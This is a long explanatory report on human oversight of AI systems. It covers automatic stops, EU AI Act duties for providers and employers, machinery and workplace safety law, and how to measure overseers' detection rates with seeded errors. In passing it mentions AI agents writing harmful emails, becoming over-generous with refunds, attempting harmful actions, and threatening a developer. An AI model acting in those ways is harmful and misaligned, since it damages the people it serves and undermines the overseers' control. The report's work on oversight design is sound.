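| An agent writes a harmful email that the system holds for ten minutes | 10 minutes | A person who receives an alert, with the email staying on hold if they don't reply |
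| An agent gradually becomes too generous with refunds | Days | A person who reviews the totals each day |

Automatic protection can also cause accidents. Uber suppressed emergency braking because a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash behind it. The company later removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a loop about a mile long. MCAS is a stronger example because it was meant to protect the aircraft from a dangerous nose-up position. It relied on one sensor, could act repeatedly, and could eventually overpower the pilots. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull.

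The same precautions apply to an automatic stop for an AI agent. It should use more than one signal where a false alarm would be damaging, do only what is needed to make the situation safe, and let a person override it once they have had time to think. It should also tell the overseer clearly what it has done, because several alarms at once would cause the same problem the 737 MAX pilots had.

The overseer then works mainly before and after the emergency. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches performance over many tasks and has the system redesigned or retrained. In systemic oversight, a person decides how fast the car may go, what the agent may delete and how much it may spend. They also review each automatic stop and near miss, and tighten the limits when the system comes too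 close to them. This work still needs skill and authority, but it does not require anyone to react within three seconds.

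## What the law requires of developers and employers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system, and the deployer, usually the employer that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose the overseers and support them.

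Both articles cover only high-risk systems, and neither applies yet. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in recruitment, education or lending, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent or a filter for social media posts is not normally high-risk, so the two articles do not help most people who supervise one.

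### Six abilities an overseer must have

Suppose a recruiter oversees software that ranks job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to deliver the software in a form that enables the recruiter to do six things. The last column gives an example of how to meet each requirement.

| Ability | What the provider must make possible | Example |
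|---|---|---|
| Understand | Knowing the system's relevant capacities and limits | Test results showing that it ranks people with foreign degrees less accurately |
| Monitor | Following its operation and detecting anomalies | A weekly chart of how many men and women it shortlists |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering the tendency to rely too much on its output | A step in which the recruiter rates some applicants before seeing their rank |
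| Interpret | Reading the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Override | Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding or reversing its output | A control that moves an applicant up the list |
| Stop | Interrupting the system so that it halts in a safe state | A switch that also holds back any unsent rejection emails |

The provider has these duties only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build a measure into the system or specify one for the employer to carry out. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

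*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's mistakes is not effective enough, the provider has to design the agent so that people can also oversee it in advance. On that reading, a stop button would not be enough for a high-risk agent that can do irreversible damage in nine seconds.

### What the employer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, it must tell the affected workers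 and their representatives. Breaches of either article can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Staff may have the authority to override a system on paper but not in practice. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help job seekers received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A record of who overrode the system, when, and what happened next would be much better evidence.

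Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These could include risks to the overseer, such as being crushed by a machine. But the six abilities all concern control over the system. None of them limits how long someone watches it or how many violent images they see, so overseers depend mainly on workplace safety law to protect their health.

### When the duties begin

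Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty, which the EU weakened in July 2026 |
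| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk systems in most regulated products; new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

If a system is already on the market on the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same system are exempt too. A company could therefore buy an unchanged recruitment tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 to the people who oversee it. Products built on language models change often, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

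The literacy duty covers all AI systems, including coding agents. Providers and employers originally had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects this to mean keeping training records without certifying each person's competence. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will also impose a stricter duty to provide competent, trained overseers.

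### Robots and other machinery

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Several of its requirements for manufacturers protect the person next to the machine. Manufacturers must minimise the fatigue and the physical and psychological stress that the machine causes. They should also avoid designs in which monitoring requires lengthy concentration, a principle already in the directive. Because attention declines early in a long watch, a manufacturer would have trouble defending a design that requires a technician to watch a robot cell all afternoon.

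The new regulation adds psychological stress from interacting with a machine, whether people share its space or work with it directly. It also covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which can change how they act after installation. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must prevent it from learning settings that could create a hazard. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is about to do in a way people can understand. Manufacturers can use the standard ISO 10218 to help meet these legal requirements.

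The 2026 amendments took machinery out of most of the AI Act to avoid duplicate rules. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so a robot's manufacturer will have to make human oversight possible. But the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, so the duty to assign oversight to someone with enough training and authority will not carry over to the factory that buys the robot. The factory must still train and protect the technician who oversees the robot under workplace safety law.

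### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 of the AI Act is wrong to place the duty concerning automation bias on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload and the working environment also contribute to the bias, and the employer controls many of these factors. The wording gives providers an incentive to add a warning and do nothing else. Training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, so a warning probably wouldn't either. Because the Act names no other bias, providers may also encourage overseers to reject good advice from the system.

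Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision seldom reveals why someone made it. An investigator may not even be able to tell whether the decision was bad. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider treats it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. If it had picked one more woman, the rates would have been equal. The employer might reasonably consider the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which need not follow the provider's threshold.

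Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires *effective* oversight, so a warning that changes nobody's behaviour should not satisfy it. They also read Article 26 as requiring employers to deal with the causes of over-reliance they control, because overseers must have the "necessary" training and support. An expert could then assess the working conditions without having to establish what an overseer was thinking. If the log shows that a recruiter approved 200 rankings in 20 minutes, an average of six seconds each, the recruiter can't have checked them properly.

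A provider could set a maximum caseload in its instructions, which Article 26 requires the employer to follow. But the article also leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's measures, so a court might have to decide whether such a limit is binding.

Technical standards could settle some of this earlier. European standards bodies are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, to put the rules on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. The checklist would help most if it covered workload, breaks and staffing.

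### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies require. He argues that the policies also legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks the output. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

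Recent evidence gives Green some support. The EDPS cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Recruitment and lending are among the areas where the AI Act will rely on human oversight.

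Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight should address risks "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and good data. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell an inaccurate high-risk system and rely on a reviewer to make up for it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that "effective" oversight requires more than having a person present.

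This reply does not work for systems that avoid the high-risk rules because someone reviews their output. For example, software that looks for departures from earlier decisions can fall outside those rules if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasons and register the system, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act sets no standard for the review. A system could therefore be exempt from the requirement for effective oversight because a careless person reviews its output, which is close to what Green feared.

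### The data protection supervisor's advice

Employers can improve oversight before any of these duties apply. In September 2025, the EDPS offered practical advice, which it said was not an interpretation of the law. The advice begins with stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours. Poor conditions harm content moderators' decisions as well as their health.

The EDPS also wants the time allowed for review to depend on how difficult the decision is. Judging whether a photograph of a driver shows an offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving. Training should include real cases in which the system failed, since direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. Critical decisions should have a second reviewer. Outside auditors should examine how people work with the system as well as its accuracy.

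The EDPS also warns employers not to make the overseer a scapegoat after an accident. None of this is binding, but a court-appointed expert could use it to judge whether an overseer had the "necessary support".

### Workplace safety law

In the EU, the main protection for an overseer's health is the 1989 Framework Directive, which makes employers responsible for workers' safety and health in every aspect related to their work. Employers must assess risks, deal with them at source and adapt the work to the individual, in particular to reduce monotony and work at a fixed pace. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2001 that employers must assess all risks, which includes psychological ones even though the directive does not list them. A 1990 directive on screen work also requires employers to assess mental stress and plan regular breaks or changes of activity.

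These duties already cover an overseer who watches an AI system all day, whether or not the system is high-risk. But the duties are general, and no EU directive limits how many agents one person may oversee or how much violent material they may view in a day. Enforcement varies between countries, and some, including Belgium and Denmark, have more specific rules on psychological risks.

US federal law is much narrower. OSHA has no standard for psychological hazards, so employers have only a general duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or "serious physical harm". OSHA can penalise a factory that fails to lock out a robot, but would find it hard to act against a company whose reviewers develop PTSD from what they read. Employers also need not record a mental illness as work-related unless the worker volunteers a qualified professional's opinion that it is, so federal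 injury records are bound to miss many cases. Workers may be able to claim compensation under state law, but some states exclude mental illness that does not follow a physical injury.

ISO 45003, an international guideline from 2021, gives employers in either place more detail. It lists too much work, too little work, machine-paced work, isolation and exposure to traumatic events as hazards that an employer should identify and control. The guideline is not legally binding, but a company that promises in a contract to follow it may be liable if it doesn't. A client that outsources content moderation could require this of its contractor.

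Newer laws deal with algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or evaluates work. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to implement the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work such as deliveries through an app. These companies have to assess the psychological risks their automated systems pose to the workers they employ, and must not use the systems to put undue pressure on them. The people who oversee the systems must have the authority to override decisions. The company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job, a protection that Article 26 of the AI Act does not include.

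In the United States, Illinois has restricted AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, but its law concerns discrimination and not workload.

The AI Act can also cover software that monitors overseers. An AI system that an employer uses to evaluate reviewers' performance from their approval logs is likely to be high-risk. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer should take legal advice before using such software to look for burnout or attachment.

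### One employer's duties

An online marketplace in Spain in December 2026 might employ a recruiter who oversees software that ranks applicants and a technician who maintains a warehouse robot controlled by a learned model. It might also have six moderators who review messages that a filter has flagged as violent or sexual, and ten developers who supervise coding agents.

Employers already have to assess and reduce the risks to people who supervise AI systems. Technicians need a lockout procedure, content moderators need limits on exposure and access to support, and developers need a workload that does not exhaust them. Employers must also support the AI literacy of all these workers. If a recruiter simply accepts an AI system's ranking of candidates, data protection law may treat a rejection as an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice took that approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German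 credit agency, which depended on whether a lender's decision rested decisively on SCHUFA's score.

EU countries must implement a new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes the directive's disclosure duties and its presumptions for cases in which a defect is too complex to prove. A technician injured by a defective new robot could therefore find it easier to claim against the manufacturer. The moderators would gain less, because a filter that correctly sends them a violent message is not defective.

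A robot that the manufacturer puts on the market on or after 20 January 2027 will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation. If the robot's AI is high-risk, new models of it will also have to meet the additional requirements by August 2028. From 2 December 2027, the recruiter should have the six abilities and the support that Article 26 requires, unless the software is an older model whose design has not changed significantly. Articles 14 and 26 will probably never apply to the filter or the coding agents.

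The law may not cover several of the harms. No rule clearly requires the company to keep its developers able to repair code by hand. Safety law applies if a developer's attachment to an agent makes the developer ill, but not if it only makes the developer reluctant to switch the agent off. China's rules on human-like AI would not cover a tool like this either. If an agent threatened a developer, the company might argue that it could not have foreseen the threat, because such behavior is known mainly from simulations. A prosecutor might find no person who intended the threat. If the company moved its moderation to a contractor in Kenya, EU safety law would not protect the new moderators.

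The recruiter could also take the blame for a discriminatory ranking that nobody had time to check. The Platform Work Directive does not protect the recruiter, because a marketplace for goods does not organise people's work through its app. The company could write similar protection into its overseers' contracts.

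## Testing whether human oversight works

An employer can limit workloads, redesign approval steps and rehearse emergency stops, and still not know whether its overseers catch mistakes. The records companies usually keep aren't enough to tell. An approval log shows only that somebody clicked, and a training certificate shows only what a person knew on the day of the course. A low override rate may mean that the agent is seldom wrong, that overseers miss most of its mistakes or, as in some Polish employment offices, that managers discourage staff from disagreeing with the system.

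Overseers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether their oversight works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden defect in just 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who knew the programming language well did better, but those with more experience using agents did not.

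### What to measure

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating oversight by detection, quality of intervention, time, mental load and recovery, and not by whether an approval step exists. An employer could begin with these measures:

- **Detection rate:** the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches.
- **False rejection rate:** the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects.
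- **Time to intervene:** the time from the first sign of an error until the system is safe, for the slowest cases as well as on average.
- **Final accuracy:** the share of cases that end correctly when the person works alone, when the AI works alone, and when they work together.

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 insurance claims, gets 40 of them wrong, and an overseer reviews them all.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts | Total |
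|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| AI was right | 48 | 912 | 960 |

The detection rate is 75% and the false rejection rate is 5%. If each rejection reverses the AI's decision, the overseer corrects 30 mistakes but creates 48 new ones, so 58 claims end up wrong, compared with 40 for the AI alone. If each rejection instead goes to a second person who always decides correctly, only 10 mistakes remain, but that person has to review 78 claims.

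How a person performs without the AI can help explain why they performed poorly with it. Someone who judges a claim correctly alone but accepts the AI's wrong answer is relying on it too much, while someone who gets the claim wrong either way needs to learn more about claims. Tests of unaided skill can supply part of this comparison if they use similar cases.

Two overseers with the same ability can also have different detection rates because one is more willing to reject. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates ability from willingness. Its standard measure of ability is:

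d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The overseer above has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.64, or about 2.3. A colleague who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs also has a d′ of about 2.3. Training this colleague to spot errors may achieve little, because the problem is reluctance to reject outputs.

The formula assumes that wrong outputs vary as much as correct ones. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that this does not hold for airport X-rays and that a version allowing threats to vary more worked better. An employer that doesn't want to do this analysis should at least report both rates. It also has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more error. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on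 aviation security, calls this an inherently subjective value judgement, so a statistician can't make it for the employer.

### How airports use seeded errors

Nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing the total number of errors, and records of ordinary work don't include the errors that everyone missed. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes deliberately placed in a system's output, solve this problem.

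Airports have used the method for years under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of images. The screener decides whether the bag needs a search, and the software records the decision and gives feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

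The best evidence for the method is four years of data from one European airport. Buser analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners, and 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats were also more likely to catch the real items. But they caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so projected-threat scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

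One reason is that some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% of those projected into bags.

Poor administration can also spoil the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) incomplete projection data for every year from 2009 to 2014. TSA had also found one of its covert testing programmes unreliable, with pass rates probably higher than officers' true performance, and then hired a contractor to run independent tests. In 2017, TSA analysed several months of projection data and concluded that projected threats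 kept officers alert but were of little use for designing training.

### Seeding errors in an AI system's work

An employer could adapt the method for a team that supervises refund agents. Someone outside the team's management would collect real mistakes from past incidents, such as a refund sent to the wrong customer, and write new versions of them. Software would insert these into the normal queue at random times and record what the overseer did and how long the overseer took. Soon afterwards, it would tell the overseer which case was a test.

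A seeded error must not cause harm if the overseer approves it. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, for instance, the dangerous commands never ran. If the seeded error is a refund, the software should block it whatever the overseer decides, and someone should check that the block works before the first test. Errors that could injure a technician should be tested in a robot simulator. Seeing a violent image can harm a moderator even when the image is seeded, so it should count towards their daily exposure limit.

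Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones in kind. If every test is a refund with an extra zero, overseers will learn to look for zeros and may miss a plausible amount sent to the wrong account. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed between 8% and 75% of hidden defects, depending on the task. An employer could therefore get almost any detection rate it wanted by choosing which errors to plant, and comparisons between people are fair only if they face errors of similar difficulty. Old errors need replacing too. Buser recommends changing about 10% of the images each year so that screeners don't memorise them.

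The rarity of real errors is harder to reproduce in a test. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes simulated video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, but 25% when threats were frequent. Planting errors frequently therefore makes people more alert and overstates their usual performance. But planting them rarely makes the test slow. An overseer who reviews 200 outputs a day would need 200 working days to encounter 40 planted errors if one output in 1,000 contained one, compared with five days if one in 25 did.

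An employer can plant errors often to keep people alert and give them feedback. Rare tests, run when errors are not being planted often and with results pooled across the team, would give a better estimate of how many real errors people miss. These tests should not all follow a known failure, because people may be more alert just after one. Participants in the coding study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest the extra alertness can fade quickly.

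### How many seeded errors are enough

An overseer who catches 30 of 40 seeded errors has an observed detection rate of 75%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 86% (the 95% confidence interval). If a colleague catches 34 of 40, or 85%, the gap could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 85%, the employer would need to test each person on about 250 seeded errors.

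Buser reached a similar conclusion by measuring reliability, which is how closely two sets of results from the same people agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the person. The standard formula for predicting reliability, which fitted the airport data well, is:

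new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. If a test with 100 threats has a reliability of 0.7, a test with 40 would have a reliability of only 0.48, and reaching 0.8 would take about 170 threats. The figures will differ at other workplaces, because reliability also depends on how much the overseers really differ. At the airport, the number of threats needed to reach 0.7 rose from 92 to 205 over the four years, probably because most screeners had become good at spotting the images.

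Results for a whole team are much more precise. If ten overseers together catch 300 of 400 errors, the interval is about 71% to 79%. Most employers should therefore use seeded errors mainly to judge the oversight arrangement, and only cautiously to judge individual overseers.

### Splitting the results by hour

The same 40 errors can show whether performance falls during a shift, provided the software spreads them evenly and each hour has a similar mix of easy and difficult ones.

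| Hour of shift | One overseer | Ten overseers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Second | 8 of 10 | 80 of 100 |
| Third | 7 of 10 | 70 of 100 |
| Fourth | 6 of 10 | 60 of 100 |

This decline could be due to chance if only one person shows it, but if ten people do, chance is a very unlikely explanation and the employer should shorten the sessions.

The employer should also split the results by workload. In a four-month field study, Buser let a group of airport screeners work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their detection rate fell with time only when they handled unusually many images per minute. But they could stop whenever they felt tired, and sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the results for the final minutes come from people who still felt able to continue.

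*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four studies of whether vigilance declines over time in real jobs. One found that radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, while another found no decline among 16 operators. An employer's own results are a better basis for setting session lengths than any general rule.

### Indirect signs and how they mislead

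Seeded errors take time to build up, so managers may also watch for the warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues list, such as faster reviews, fewer requests for evidence and fewer overrides.

Some evidence supports using review time as a measure of oversight. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Part of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. Reviews can also get shorter because reviewers gain practice or the agent presents its changes more clearly.

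Overseers may request less evidence because the approval prompt already contains what they used to ask for, or because answers arrive too late to be useful, which is a fault in the system, not the overseer. They may override the agent less often simply because it has improved, which an employer can check by having an expert examine a random sample of approved outputs. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners adjust how closely they watch an agent based on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available, so less checking of low-risk work may be sensible.

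Measuring activity is counterproductive if it penalises careful people. On average, participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that treats not typing as idleness would have flagged the better overseers. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, and heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish them at all.

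Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, since high trust alone does not prove that oversight is careless. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded 392 decisions about whether to delegate to an AI system. In 79% of the cases where people reported high trust, they still chose to verify the system's work or do without it.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. A manager could start a conversation when someone's rating falls below their usual level, but couldn't use the ratings to rank staff.

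When few overseers are inattentive, even a fairly accurate sign of inattention will mostly flag people who are paying attention. Suppose 10 of 100 overseers have stopped checking properly, and a sign flags 8 of them along with 18 of the other 90. Then 18 of the 26 people flagged, more than two-thirds, are doing their job. Giving the flagged overseers more seeded errors can then show which of them need help.

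### Comparing ways of overseeing an agent

The same measures can help an employer choose how to organise oversight. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected their ability to correct one. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not improve people's success at stopping them by as much. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

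A detection rate alone would miss that benefit. Suppose an agent under one strategy attempts 20 harmful actions in 100 tasks and its overseer stops 10. Under a second strategy, it attempts 8 and the overseer stops 3. The detection rate is lower under the second strategy, 38% against 50%, but only 5 harmful actions get through instead of 10. Employers should count the harmful actions that take effect as well as those that people catch. This fits the definition by Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how much it reduces harm.

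Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with manipulative web designs, such as hidden terms and defaults that favour the seller. Supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on a split screen, and they became less aware of the rest of the page.

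These experiments used short tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. An employer could run a more relevant trial by randomly assigning its own teams to two approval designs for a month and planting the same errors in both.

### Monitoring the overseers' health

A test that measures only detection rates can miss harm to the people doing the work. In a laboratory experiment by Buser, screeners who worked for an hour without breaks detected threats as well as those who rested every 20 minutes, but reported more distress. In the later field study, screeners completed a short stress questionnaire every three weeks. Those allowed longer sessions reported no more distress than the others, perhaps because they could decide when to stop.

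Employers should use validated questionnaires, which researchers have tested for consistency and for whether they measure what they are meant to. The NASA Task Load Index, which Dissanayake and colleagues used after each task, measures mental demand, effort and frustration. The Occupational Fatigue Exhaustion Recovery scale separates tiredness after a shift from chronic fatigue. The PCL-5 covers 20 symptoms of PTSD and suits people who review disturbing material, though a high score is not a diagnosis.

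Dependence is harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from a lasting pattern of using the system in place of one's own judgement. Seeded errors can reveal overreliance. To detect the lasting pattern, an employer can combine a questionnaire on problematic AI use with unaided skill tests and rehearsed shutdowns. The questionnaires come from research on ordinary users, so their cut-off scores may not suit overseers.

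The first questionnaire should come before someone starts the job, so that later scores have a baseline. After that, a short one every few weeks and a longer one twice a year would be reasonable. The employer should also invite former workers to take part, since the most distressed may be among them.

Incident and near-miss reports cover events that a questionnaire would not. In a near miss, a technician might step back just before a robot arm moves, an overseer might wake to find an approval prompt on the screen, or someone might cancel an agent's email seconds before it is sent. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation so that crews don't have to report their mistakes directly to the regulator. An employer could likewise have an outside body receive reports, remove names and pass on the lessons. Confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones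 because someone can ask the reporter questions. Reports should increase when such a system opens, and managers should not treat the increase as a decline in safety.

### Limiting the harm that testing can do

Planting errors to test reviewers raises the same surveillance problem as timing their reviews. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. Reviewers may become anxious if they feel watched, and will protect themselves if they fear punishment.

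Overseers can raise their scores in ways that make a test inaccurate. If the test seeds 40 errors in an AI system's output, an overseer who rejects everything catches all 40, so the score should also count false rejections. Colleagues may warn each other about the tests or learn to recognise seeded cases by their formatting. Managers also have reason to cheat if the results affect their bonuses, so someone independent should choose the errors and hold the data.

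TSA's *News & Happenings* describes covert testing as a search for weaknesses in the system and not a test of how good its officers are. That is the better approach for most employers, although the EU's minimum detection rate shows that some jobs may need an individual standard. Several limits would reduce the harm:

- The employer tells staff that seeded errors exist and why, but not when they will appear.
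- Overseers see their own results, and managers see results only for groups of at least ten.
- A coach may see one person's results to help them, but nobody may use them to set pay or to discipline anyone.
- An independent health provider holds the questionnaires and contacts anyone who needs help.
- The employer deletes individual records after a fixed period, such as six months, unless the law requires it to keep them longer.
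- The employer does not collect keystrokes, eye movements or heart rates, because they intrude on people and are poor evidence of oversight.

Someone who keeps missing dangerous errors after rest and training shouldn't continue in the role. The coach needs a way to raise the problem once there are enough test results to judge it reliably, and the employer should offer the person other work at the same pay. Otherwise people will have good reason to hide their difficulties.

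### Deciding in advance what happens after a poor result

An employer should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because a manager with a deadline can nearly always find a reason to accept a bad number. The minimum detection rate follows from how much harm the employer will tolerate:

minimum detection rate = 1 − A / (N × e)

N is the number of outputs in a period, e is the share that contain a serious error, and A is the largest acceptable number of missed errors. If agents produce 10,000 outputs a month, 0.2% contain a serious error, and the employer will accept no more than 4 missed errors, overseers must catch at least 80% of the serious errors.

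The team that caught 300 of 400 seeded errors fails this test because the top of its interval, 79%, is below the threshold. One overseer who caught 30 of 40 has neither passed nor failed, because the interval from 60% to 86% includes the threshold. Where a miss could injure someone, the employer should keep the system under tighter limits until the bottom of the team's interval is above the threshold. If the seeded errors are easier or more frequent than real ones, the threshold should be higher.

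The response should depend on the kind of failure:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Detection falls late in the shift or when the queue is long | Rest, shorter sessions and fewer agents per person |
| One person repeatedly misses errors that colleagues catch | Retraining, then a new test |
| Most people miss the same kind of error | Redesign of the approval step, or an automatic check for that error |
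| People notice the error but act too late | Less autonomy for the system, such as lower spending limits or a delay before actions take effect |
| The team remains below the threshold after these changes | Withdrawal of the system from that task |
| Fatigue or distress rises while detection stays good | A lighter load or less exposure, and an offer of support |

Each response needs a deadline and a named person with the authority to carry it out, including withdrawal. GAO found that the TSA had made national recommendations after covert tests without requiring airports to follow them or tracking whether they did. The agency later began monitoring each airport's improvement plan. After each change, an employer should also repeat the test with new errors before restoring any of the system's autonomy.
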